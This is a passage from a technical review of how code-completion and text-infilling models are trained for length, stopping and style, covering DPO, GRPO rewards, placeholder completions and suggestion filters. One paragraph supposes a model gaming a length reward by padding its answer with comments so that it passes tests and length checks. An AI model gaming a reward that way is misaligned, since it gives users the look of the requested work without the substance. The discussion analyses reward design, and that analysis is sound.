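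A similar rule could train an infilling model to prefer the shorter of two working infills, but never a short one that fails over one that works. This would remove a lot of needless code. But it would also teach the model to leave out input checks that some programmers want, as long as the tests pass without them.

### Mellum's preference pairs

JetBrains trained its Mellum models for code completion in its editors. The judgments used in preference training came from another language model, although the abstract of *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) says the training used "feedback from real-world scenarios". The paper mentions user data only as a future addition.

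The models have 4 billion parameters and receive both the prefix and the suffix. Before preference training, JetBrains fine-tuned them on realistic gaps of at most 700 characters, such as function and loop bodies. This cut the average infill from about 16 lines to 7 or 8, but the models still wrote verbose code and sometimes filled an empty method with a stub.

To fix this, the researchers sampled several infills for each gap at different temperatures. They had a language model score the infills and used the scores to choose good and bad examples for DPO. They also made the gaps more realistic and used a parser to split long ones into shorter pieces in a better style.

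The table shows the results for the version trained on all languages. JetComplete is JetBrains' own benchmark, with gaps chosen by the same tool as the training gaps. Its KK score is the share of an infill's lines that come before the first one with no close match in the original code, so extra lines at the end lower it.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetComplete, exact match | 17.6% | 30.4% | 42.7% |
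| JetComplete, KK score | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| HumanEval infilling, pass@1 | 45.8% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| SAFIM, pass@1 | 49.6% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| RepoBench, exact match | 27.5% | 28.5% | 24.4% |

On JetComplete, exact matches rose by 12 points after DPO, and the average number of lines moved closer to the original code's. A model can't match the original exactly unless it stops in the same place, so better stopping probably explains part of the gain. The KK score is more relevant to users than most metrics. On infills of several lines, it agreed with people's ratings of usefulness better than exact match did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement).

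Scores fell by four points on RepoBench and slightly on the other two public benchmarks. Pavlichenko and colleagues point out that RepoBench scores only the first line of an infill, so better stopping can't raise the score. That doesn't explain why the score fell.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the preferences, because the preference stage introduced shorter, more realistic targets too. Ordinary fine-tuning on those targets, which the paper does not test, might have shortened the infills just as much.

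In Python, users accepted 34% of suggestions from a cloud model similar to Mellum, compared with 26% from JetBrains' older local model. These figures from real use don't isolate the effect of the DPO stage, because the local model is 40 times smaller and the comparison covers the whole system.

DPO improved the default length and style of Mellum's completions, but the model's input has no place for a programmer to ask for a different length or style.

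### Pairs made from reference code

Many researchers have no users to learn from, so they compute rewards from existing code. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), few of them run the completed code, because a completion is often a fragment that can't run alone and building a whole project for every sample is slow. Most of the completion methods in the survey reward similarity to the original code or rank that code above the model's own attempts.

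*Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with a model called aiXcoder-7B-v2. The goal was for the model to make better use of other files in a project, for example by calling an existing function instead of rewriting it. The model also receives the prefix and suffix of the current file.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on half of their 120,000 examples. The fine-tuned model then wrote ten completions for each example in the other half. For DPO, the researchers used up to three wrong completions per example as rejected answers and paired each with the original code as the preferred answer. This produced 75,169 pairs without human judgments.

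The filter that picks the rejected answers affects length. The table shows the filter applied to the `area` function, where the original line is `a = w * h`.

| The model's completion | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| `a = w + h` | Becomes a rejected answer |
| Nothing | Dropped |
| `a = w * h` | Dropped, because it is the original |
| `a = w * h` and `print(a)` | Dropped, because it contains the original |

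The last row is a typical spurious infill. It would be an ideal rejected answer for teaching a model to stop, but the filter removes every case like it. The rejected answers all contain mistakes, so the DPO stage has no direct examples of a correct completion that went on too long.

DPO did little for accuracy either. The average exact-match rate over the whole test rose from 60.4% to 67.3% with fine-tuning and to 68.0% with DPO. The test would also miss some changes in where completions stop, because it scores only the first non-empty line when the missing code is a function call.

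When whole programs are available, unit tests can produce preference pairs. In *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed blocks from solutions to 5,000 programming problems and had Qwen2.5-Coder models fill each gap five times. They paired an infill that passed the tests with a similar one that failed.

Infilling has been used to solve a problem with DPO on whole programs. If two programs differ in only one line, DPO lowers the probability of both the wrong line and the correct code that follows it. Infilling moves that correct code into the prompt as the suffix, so the loss covers only the block that differs.

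Ren and colleagues' method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary HumanEval problems from 88.4% to 90.9%, while standard DPO left it unchanged. They didn't test infilling or measure length. Their method also can't discourage harmless but unnecessary code, because such code passes the tests and could become the preferred answer.

### GRPO and a bonus for one line

DPO learns from pairs that researchers prepare in advance. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates new answers throughout training and learns from how they compare with one another. For each prompt, the current model writes $G$ answers, and a reward function scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

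$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The objective is then the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

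minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a small fraction $\epsilon$ in one step. Older methods such as PPO usually train a second network to estimate how good an answer should be, which GRPO replaces with the group's average.

GRPO can introduce a length bias even if the reward ignores length. The common version described in *DLER* divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.05 in a bad infill of 20 tokens, but only −0.01 in a bad infill of 100 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of a long mistake less than each token of a short one.

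In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train IntentCoder, a model that writes the next line of a file. It receives the code before the cursor and relevant code from other files, but no suffix. Before each completion, it writes a passage, averaging about 20 tokens, on what the programmer is probably trying to do.

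When the researchers let the model write freely, it often continued past the line they wanted. GRPO makes this worse because every token in an answer shares the same advantage. If the first line is right and the answer scores well, the training also reinforces the unwanted lines after it. Dai and colleagues call this reward leakage, and they added a bonus for answers of exactly one line to prevent it. The full reward is

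$$R = (1 + R_{\text{names}})\, R_{\text{edit}} + 0.2\, R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{line}}.$$

$R_{\text{edit}}$ measures how similar the answer is to the original line, character by character, and $R_{\text{names}}$ measures how well their variable, function and class names match. Both range from 0 to 1. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout, and $R_{\text{line}}$ is 1 if it has exactly one line.

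Suppose the original line is again `a = w * h` and the model writes four answers in the right layout. Edit similarity in the table is 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text.

| Answer | Edit similarity | Name match | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = w * h` | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| `a = w + h` | 0.89 | 1.0 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| `a = w * h` and `return a` | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.20 | −0.99 |
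| `return w * h` | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.20 | −0.99 |

The one-line bonus has little effect here. The third answer loses 0.1 for having two lines, but ten times as much because the extra line makes it less similar to the original. If all the answers in a group have one line, the bonus cancels out.

The table also shows a weakness of rewards based on reference code. Adding the sides instead of multiplying them is wrong, but it earns almost the full reward because it differs from the reference by only one character. The last two answers compute the right area, yet the training discourages both. The last one is even a reasonable completion of the prefix, which doesn't show that the original author stored the area in `a` first. A suffix of `return a` would have shown this.

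Dai and colleagues defend the name match by arguing that a line in a real project usually has to refer to particular functions and variables. This is often true of calls to functions in other files, but less true of a local variable that the line creates.

The table compares IntentCoder with other ways of training the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. It shows exact matches on RepoBench, which has 3,000 test lines in each language.

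| Training | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the official instruct version | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 31.5% |
| The aiXcoder-7B-v2 method | 38.8% | 33.0% |
| GRPO, rewarding only exact matches | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| IntentCoder | 42.5% | 35.9% |

IntentCoder's more detailed reward helped in Java, but in Python it beat simple GRPO by only 0.8 points, a difference of about 24 lines. The exact-match reward already discourages extra lines, because a two-line answer can't match a single line. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of removing several other parts of their method, but not the one-line bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

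IntentCoder always prompts for the next line and always gives the bonus for writing one line. A model that wrote one line regardless of the requested length would earn the same reward, so the training teaches a very strict default of one line. This default suits a tool that completes one line at a time, but the bonus would be an obstacle when a gap needs five lines.

### Whether any of this teaches a requested length

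The methods differ in where their judgments of completions come from and in whether the model is given the text after the gap. None of them trains a model on different length requests for the same gap.

| Method | Source of the judgments | Suffix in the input | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Users' accepts and rejects | Not specified | Size affects the reward; change in length not reported |
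| GitHub Copilot | Quality, relevance and helpfulness criteria | Yes | Default adjusted with a penalty on comments |
| Mellum | Another language model | Yes | Default closer to the original length |
| aiXcoder-7B-v2 | Original code | Yes | No direct training on when to stop |
| Ren and colleagues | Unit tests | Yes, for infilling | Not measured |
| IntentCoder | Original code | No | Always one line |

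IntentCoder's training doesn't include a suffix, so a model can't learn from it to connect a completion to the code after the gap, however well the training controls the number of lines.

Training a model to follow length requests would need only a small change to IntentCoder's bonus. The prompt could ask for one line in some cases and five in others, and the bonus could go to answers with the requested number of lines. *LARFT* showed that a reward of this kind works for prose.

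In code, the rest of the reward would penalize a model for following a request that departs from the original. If the request is for the six-line version of `area` and the original has one line, a model that obeys loses far more in edit similarity than it gains from a bonus of 0.1. Mellum's exact-match and KK scores would also count that answer as a failure. Unit tests accept a working infill of any length, so a reward could require an answer to pass the tests and then check its length against the request. Padding would be the obvious way to hack this reward. A model asked for six lines could write `a = w * h` and five comments, much as GitHub's early version did, and pass both checks.

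User feedback could help detect the padding, because a programmer who asked for input checks would reject five comments. For this to work, the editor would have to record each request with the user's reaction and include the request in the model's input. Cursor's published method records the reaction but doesn't include a written request.

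## Leaving gaps or showing nothing when intent is unclear

When neither the code nor a written request shows what the user wants, even a well-trained model has to guess. But a code editor doesn't have to show a complete guess. The model can leave a gap for the user to fill, or the editor can show nothing or ask a question.

### Placeholders for missing details

Programmers often want most of a suggestion but not all of it. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 3 million logged interactions with code completion at Tencent. In about 61% of them, users either accepted a suggestion and then edited it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar to it. This suggests that models often get the structure right and a detail wrong, although the figure isn't an exact error rate because people also edit code when they change their minds.

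Their remedy is adaptive placeholder completion. The model writes the code it can predict and puts a placeholder where a detail is unclear. The user presses Tab to jump to the placeholder and fill it in. In one example, a web function needs a line that gives its address and the type of request it handles. An ordinary model guesses `@approval_bp.route('/start_approval', methods=['POST'])`. With placeholders, shown here as □, the line is `@approval_bp.route('/□', methods=['□'])`.

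The idea of leaving gaps is older than most infilling models. In *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a model, Grammformer, to write sketches, which are code with holes where the model is uncertain. They had no examples of code with holes, so they used reinforcement learning. Part of the reward treats each hole as a wildcard and gives zero if the sketch can't match the user's code. If it can match, this part of the reward is the number of tokens the model wrote divided by the number in the user's code. For example, if the user's next line is `ID = sys.argv[2]`, the sketch `□ = sys.argv[2]` contains seven of its eight tokens and scores 0.875, while guessing the wrong name instead of leaving a hole scores zero.

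*R-U-SURE?* (2023) keeps the model's guess but marks the parts the user may want to change. It chooses which parts to mark by estimating how useful the suggestion would be for a range of things the user might want.

### When a placeholder costs less than a guess

Zhu and colleagues derive a rule for when to leave a gap. Let $C_{HC}$ be the cost of finding and correcting a wrong token, and $C_{PC}$ the cost of filling a placeholder. A correct token costs nothing. If the most likely token has probability $P_{\max}$, guessing it costs $(1 - P_{\max})\,C_{HC}$ on average, while a placeholder always costs $C_{PC}$. The placeholder is therefore cheaper when

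$$P_{\max} < 1 - \frac{C_{PC}}{C_{HC}}.$$

If filling a gap takes 0.4 times as much effort as correcting an error ($C_{HC}$), the threshold is 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the expected effort of correcting a guess is $0.5\,C_{HC}$, so the model should leave a placeholder, which takes $0.4\,C_{HC}$ to fill. At a probability of 0.8, the expected effort of correcting a guess falls to $0.2\,C_{HC}$, so the model should write the token.

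The rule depends on the true probability that the guess is right, but according to the paper, models are often confidently wrong. If a model is 90% confident but right only half the time, the rule would make it guess in places where leaving a gap would be better.

The cost ratio is also uncertain. The paper estimates it at 0.62 to 0.69 by dividing the average editing effort with placeholders by the average without them. But these averages cover whole completions, and the parts that both models write equally well add the same effort to both, which pushes the ratio toward 1. The ratio for a single uncertain token is probably lower, so the threshold should be higher than the 0.31 to 0.38 that these estimates imply.

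### What high entropy does and doesn't show

The paper's main theorem replaces $P_{\max}$ with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

According to the theorem, a placeholder is cheaper whenever the entropy exceeds

$$H^* = \ln\left(\frac{C_{HC}}{C_{HC} - C_{PC}}\right),$$

which is about 0.51 for a cost ratio of 0.4. The proof assumes that the model is choosing between $K$ equally likely tokens. In that case $P_{\max} = 1/K = e^{-H}$, and the result follows from the rule above.

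For any other distribution, the theorem can fail. Entropy is the average of $\ln(1/p_i)$, and no token has a smaller value of this than the most likely one. So $H \ge \ln(1/P_{\max})$, which means that

$$P_{\max} \ge e^{-H}.$$

High entropy lowers this minimum, but $P_{\max}$ can still be far above it. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8 and 20 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 1.10, more than twice the threshold, so the theorem implies that the model should leave a placeholder. But the placeholder costs $0.4\,C_{HC}$, while guessing the most likely token costs $0.2\,C_{HC}$.

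The inequality proves that if the entropy is below $H^*$, $P_{\max}$ must be above the threshold, so writing the token is better than leaving a placeholder. Guaranteeing that a placeholder is better requires much higher entropy, above about 5.4 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a cost ratio of 0.4.

Zhu and colleagues call the uniform distribution a worst case, though for a given entropy it favors placeholders most. They acknowledge that real distributions are far from uniform and that the cost ratio varies, so they use the theorem only as motivation and train the model to decide where to leave gaps.

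They also tried replacing uncertain tokens with placeholders at fixed thresholds, without any training, and reported no net benefit. As the threshold became stricter, the editing effort returned to that of the original model, which was inevitable because a threshold strict enough to insert no placeholders leaves the output unchanged. The more useful comparison is between the trained model and the best fixed threshold.

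### Learning where to leave a gap

The training data came from users' edits. When a user kept a suggestion unchanged, it became an ordinary completion example. When the final code differed from the suggestion, the researchers replaced the mismatched tokens with placeholders, and dropped examples where placeholders made up more than a third of the answer. This gave 5,000 ordinary examples and 10,000 with gaps.

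The models first learned from these examples by ordinary fine-tuning, then trained further with GRPO. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, including its placeholders. Otherwise it is

$$\text{similarity} - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + 0.1\,c}\right),$$

with a minimum of −1. Similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts, and $c$ counts the wrong and missing characters, ignoring placeholders. The table applies this formula to a line that sets a discount.

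| Reference answer | Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `discount = □` | `discount = □` | 1.00 |
| `discount = □` | `discount = 0.8` | 0.62 |
| `discount = 0.8` | `discount = □` | 0.62 |
| `discount = 0.8` | `discount = 0.5` | 0.76 |

In the last two rows, a wrong number gets a higher reward than a gap because it shares more characters with the reference. A user might well prefer the gap, since a wrong discount is easy to miss. A gap gets the full reward only where the reference also has one, so when the model learns to leave a gap depends heavily on how the researchers turned edits into gaps.

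### Lower editing costs, with and without gaps

The main test has 523 completions in which annotators confirmed that each placeholder was necessary. The expected editing cost is 1 minus the similarity between the model's answer and the user's final code. Training reduced the expected editing cost by 19% to 50% across 11 models with 1.5 to 15 billion parameters.

Most of the reduction doesn't depend on placeholders, as an experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B shows.

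| Training | Answers with placeholders | Editing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Official instruct version | 0.2% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned on users' final code | 0% | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuned on code with placeholders | 63.1% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with placeholders, then GRPO | 68.3% | 36.4% |

Fine-tuning on users' final code, without placeholders, achieved 88% of the total reduction, so the model seems to have learned mainly to write what these users wanted. But the reduction may understate the value of placeholders, because the measure counts missing characters and ignores that pressing Tab and typing a value is easier than hunting for a mistake. The full training also improved ordinary infilling, raising the same model's pass rate on single-line HumanEval gaps from 58% to 83%.

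Zhu and colleagues tested the method on live users, who had 1.2 million interactions with an ordinary model and 0.6 million with the placeholder model. With the placeholder model, keystrokes and edits per completion fell 37%, from 4.89 to 3.06, and the time spent reading and editing fell 31%, from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds. Its completions were slightly longer, at 12.5 tokens instead of 11.1, so the reductions didn't come from shorter output.

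This is much stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the similarity scores. However, the paper doesn't say whether the ordinary model in the live test had been fine-tuned on users' final code. If it hadn't, some of the gain could again come from better completions rather than the gaps.

Placeholders work best when the structure is clear and a name or value is missing. They work less well when the length is uncertain. In the `area` function, it is unclear whether any input checks belong before `a = w * h`. If the programmer wants no checks, a placeholder there would be a nuisance, and Grammformer's score would count it as an error because each hole must stand for at least one token.

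### Hiding suggestions that users would reject

If most of a suggestion is doubtful, the editor can hide it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when this saves time. Let $V$ be the time to read a suggestion, $L$ the wait for it, $E$ the time to edit it after accepting it, and $W$ the time to write the code by hand. If the user accepts with probability $p$, and rejecting a suggestion doesn't change how long the code takes to write, showing it takes

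$$V + L + pE + (1 - p)W$$

on average, compared with $W$ for showing nothing. The suggestion is therefore worth showing only when

$$p > \frac{V + L}{W - E}.$$

If reading takes 2 seconds, waiting half a second, editing 2 seconds and writing by hand 12 seconds, the threshold is 25%, the same as in Cursor's simplified reward.

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict reading time well, so they predicted only whether the user would accept a suggestion. One model makes this prediction before the suggestion is generated, which can save computation, and a second makes it afterward, using the suggestion itself. Their data covered 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot for Python and saw about 169,000 suggestions.

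At one setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. Because users accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, the remaining 5.3% of the hidden ones made up about 6% of all accepted suggestions. A stricter setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, including about a fifth of the accepted ones. The paper estimates that this would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few lost acceptances, and its own figures imply about 38%.

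These results come from replaying old logs, so they don't show how programmers would respond to seeing fewer suggestions. The logs also leave out what a programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking about new code or checking a suggestion. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, adding this information raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62% to 84%.

Mozannar and colleagues also warn against using acceptance to choose what to suggest. They took correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems, cut each one off after every token, and had a model trained on acceptances rank the resulting pieces. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked piece ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, but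 the result supports the earlier calculation that rewarding acceptance favors short infills.

### Filters in live use

JetBrains has tested filters in its editors. Before it used them, only 31% of the completions it generated reached the screen, and users accepted 31% of those. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger model that decides whether to generate a completion and a filter model that decides whether to show it. Both are small classifiers that use signals such as typing speed. The filter model also uses features of the completion, and fixed rules remove code that doesn't compile.

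The table shows relative changes in live tests. An asterisk marks a change that isn't statistically significant.

| Model and language | Users in the two groups | Acceptance rate | Explicit cancellation rate | Share of code from completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
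| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

The filters made the suggestions that appeared much more likely to be useful, but they may have reduced how much of the users' code came from completion. Each of the three filter tests was too small to establish this loss, but all three showed a decrease, and the larger trigger test found a small but significant one. Acceptance rate alone doesn't capture this loss, because it can be high even when a filter hides nearly every suggestion.

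The trigger was set to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated fell by only 13.8%. Users probably changed how they worked when they saw fewer suggestions, which created more occasions to request one, and replaying logs can't capture this effect.

The model itself can also learn to suggest nothing. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the correct answer was empty in 45% of the fine-tuning examples, and versions trained to treat an empty answer as acceptable in ambiguous cases did better with live users.

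With the model unchanged, stopping the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in another form cut dismissals by 22.4%, with no significant change in acceptances. Some of the annoyance therefore came from repetition, which an editor can fix without knowing what the user wants.

### Silence, a gap or a question

None of these papers measures how long all the options take on the same code, so this example uses invented times to show what the choice depends on. Suppose the user needs 1 second to read a suggestion, 10 to correct a wrong one, 4 to fill a placeholder, 8 to write the code by hand and 2 to answer a yes-or-no question. The table gives the average total time for three values of $p$, the chance that the model's best guess is right.

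| Response | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete guess | 2 s | 5 s | 9 s |
| Placeholder | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Question, then the right code | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Nothing | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |

Guessing is best when $p$, the probability that the model is right, is above 0.6. At 0.6, guessing and leaving a gap are equally good, which matches the earlier rule for a cost ratio of 0.4. Showing nothing is better than guessing only when $p$ is below 0.3, but it is the only option that requires no attention from the user.

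The table understates the time a question takes because it leaves out the interruption. If the question broke the user's concentration and took another 5 seconds, asking would be no better than showing nothing. It would be worse for someone who already knew what to type and wanted no help. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz's analysis of such decisions therefore uses two probability thresholds to separate acting, asking and doing nothing, according to course slides by Mutlu.

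Filters are meant to detect when a user doesn't want help. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), the best predictor of whether a user would accept a suggestion was how often they had accepted recent ones. That rate gives some indication of the user's mood or task, but not of whether they want input checks in the code.

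Waiting can also reveal what the user wants. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) gives the example of a user who has typed "th" and may be writing "this" or "they", which the next letter will make clear. Similarly, a programmer who types `if` inside the `area` function probably wants a check. But the paper's simulations with an idealized typist gave no evidence that a model trained to plan such waits increased typing speed more than a fixed confidence threshold did.

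A specific question gets the information sooner. *ClarEval* (2026) tests coding agents with ambiguous instructions. When agents failed to clear up the ambiguity in single-turn settings, they most often ignored it and assumed an answer. Other agents asked questions such as "Can you provide more details?", which didn't say what was missing. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes an assistant that first uses a classifier to decide whether a request is unclear, so it doesn't question every user.

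Both papers deal with written requests, which the model can ask about. When filling a gap, it would have to find the ambiguity in the code itself. For the `area` function, a useful question would be "Check for negative sides?", which the user could answer yes or no with a single keypress. The editor could then put the answer in the instruction field of an IFIM model, which would write the version the user chose.

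## Style and infilling in prose

Few questions of style have only two answers, so a yes-or-no question usually can't settle them the way it can settle whether the `area` function should check its inputs. A writer may want a sentence to sound warmer, or more like the rest of a letter, without knowing which words would do it. A program also has no simple way to measure warmth, whereas it can measure length by counting the words in an infill.

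### Why a style is hard to specify

Unlike length, which is one number, style is a collection of habits, and a text can match some of them and break others. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked people to edit AI-written drafts to sound like their own writing. Some edits changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help", while others introduced British spelling or religious language. Few writers could have listed all these preferences in advance.

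*Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) includes tabs or spaces, naming conventions and the amount of commenting among the settings an assistant could offer programmers. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) reduce such preferences to complexity, commenting, modularity and readability. They had 73 experts rate about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets. They also had 13 language models choose between two solutions, first described in words and then written as code. The models often chose one solution from the descriptions and the other from the code. A request for "simple code" relies on a model connecting the description with the code, and this result suggests that the connection is weak.

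Style is also harder to train than length. A program can label the length of a passage removed from any document by counting its words. Labeling the style requires a person, another model or a rough substitute.

### Many good middles

Bavarian and colleagues tested generated infills on code because unit tests can score long answers, but prose has no such tests. In a story with "The letter came on Tuesday." before the gap and "She never wrote back." after it, both "Ruth read it twice and put it in a drawer" and "It was from her brother, and it was short" would fit. If the first is the original, a score based on shared words gives the second a score near zero. Liu and colleagues' tests of diffusion models on stories and reviews have this weakness.

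In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, researchers removed one to three sentences from news articles, encyclopedia articles and short stories, which left 9,142 gaps. Twenty open models filled them, and GPT-4.1 mini rated each infill from 1 to 5 on five qualities. With a moderately detailed prompt, the models averaged 3.80. Five automatic measures that compared the infills with the original text revealed little about the ratings, and none had a correlation above 0.141 with any of them.

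The ratings also don't isolate style, because tone falls under "narrative consistency" along with the timeline, the characters, and cause and effect. An infill with the right events in the wrong tone could still score well. Two people who rated 300 of the infills agreed least on narrative consistency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.72 for how smoothly the infill joined the text on both sides. When the researchers tried a second judge model, two of the compared models swapped places in the ranking.

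The benchmark capped each answer at twice the length of the missing text, so it provides little evidence about spurious length. Its results suggest that infilling works better in longer texts. Up to 16% of infills scored below 2 in texts of five or six sentences, compared with fewer than 2% in texts of 20 sentences or more. The short texts were mostly stories and the long ones mostly articles, so length may not be the only reason.

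### Matching the passage, the writer or the request

Ordinary infilling training encourages a model to match the surrounding style, because the missing text usually has the same author as the text around it. But a user may want a different style.

| Goal | What the model needs | What to compare the infill with |
|---|---|---|
| Match the passage | The prefix and suffix | The surrounding text |
| Match the writer | Samples of the writer's other work | Those samples |
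| Follow a request | A written instruction | The instruction |

These goals can conflict. If the story about the letter is solemn and its author asks for a joke, a good joke will make the infill less like the surrounding text, so a score based on similarity to that text would penalize the model for following the request. This is less of a problem for code in C³-Bench, since unit tests can at least confirm that the requested algorithm works.

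### Labels for length and word choice

Ippolito, Dugan and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Case for a Single Model that can Both Generate Continuations* that ordinary fine-tuning could give some control over infills, a month before Bavarian and colleagues suggested using instructions and feedback. They used T5, an 800-million-parameter model pretrained to restore missing spans. T5 reads the whole input before it writes, so the middle does not have to be moved to the end.

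The examples were made by cutting spans of 1 to 64 words from web pages. Half the gaps were at random positions and half at the end of the text. A marker in place of each gap gave the approximate number of missing words. Half the examples also included a phrase from the missing text, no longer than half of that text, at the end of the input after the word "Goal".

In one example, someone eats a sandwich covered in avocado and later talks to a doctor. The marker between these sentences contains a length label of 8, and the goal is "mouth was itchy". The missing sentence is "After I ate it, my mouth was itchy and tingly." It has ten words, so the label is only approximate.

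The table shows how often the fine-tuned model wrote an infill in the right length range and how often it used all the goal words.

| Text and position of the gap | Right length range | All goal words |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, random position | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Stories, random position | 88.1% | 79.7% |
| Web pages, at the end | 77.5% | 85.8% |
| Stories, at the end | 74.6% | 79.1% |

The control carried over to Reddit stories, a kind of text the model had not trained on. The model followed the length label more often when there was text after the gap, perhaps because that text showed where the sentence had to end up.

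As in C³-Bench, Ippolito and colleagues always requested the length of the original text, which the context partly reveals. They didn't test whether the model could write, for example, 30 words in a gap that had held eight. The accuracy figures cover only the fine-tuned model, so they don't show how often a model without the label would have written an infill in the right length range. Before fine-tuning, T5 tended to write infills that were too short, which suggests that the label made a difference.

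People then judged 70 examples from the Reddit stories, half of them with text after the gap. For those, they rated on a five-point scale how well each infill fitted the text before and after it. They couldn't distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original T5 in quality, so the added control doesn't seem to have made the infills worse. The raters didn't judge style, and the infills they read had no goal words.

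Goal words give only literal control over style. A writer can get "drizzle" instead of "rain", but asking for a melancholy sentence would put the word "melancholy" in it.

### Editing in place and writing in the user's voice

Newer writing tools accept broader requests. *TreeWriter* (2026) reviews several that work inside the document. TextoShop can extend, shorten or restyle a selected passage, GhostWriter adds settings for personal style, and ABScribe keeps alternative versions next to the original. In *Texterial* (2026), the user drags one block of text into another and sets how heavily the model blends them. Its prompt limits the result to the combined length of the two blocks. *LIFEBench* showed that models follow upper limits like this more easily than exact lengths.

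The best evidence on matching a writer's style comes from a 176-person experiment in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026). Each participant wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a model given the persona of "Emma", a writing coach. Participants could request a suggestion, which appeared at the cursor as one sentence of at most 30 tokens. The model was prompted to write the next sentence, so the task was closer to continuation than to infilling.

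Half the participants also submitted a sample of their writing. GPT-4o wrote five descriptions of the sample's style, including features such as tone and sentence structure, and the editor added them to the prompt. In the table, the first two columns of results compare each task with the email. The last column compares participants with and without personalized suggestions. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant.

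| Measure | Generic suggestions | Coach | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the text is one's own (1–7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Mental load (1–7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05* |
| Quality of the text (1–7) | −0.28 | −0.18* | −0.01* |
| Share of the text from AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

Personalization made people use more of the model's text, yet they also felt that more of the result was theirs. Quality didn't change, as scored by two human raters and GPT-4o. The first two columns are harder to interpret because the tasks differed in genre as well as in the help available.

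Nobody scored whether the suggestions matched the writers' styles. Only the personalized group had to supply a writing sample, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which writers felt more ownership when they put in more effort. Some of the 0.43 points could come from the effort of supplying the sample. A comparison group whose samples the editor did not use would separate the effect of that effort from the effect of personalization.

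Their examples also show that the surrounding text isn't always enough to convey the user's style. The model had the user's draft in both conditions, but without the style descriptions it often used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise". Some suggestions sounded much more confident than the text around them.

### When the writer and the measure disagree

Baumler and colleagues' experiment shows that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. They analyzed data from 81 people who wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote alone for some tasks and edited a draft of about 150 words by OpenAI's o4-mini for others. The researchers measured style with embeddings, lists of numbers that a network computes so that texts by the same author end up close together.

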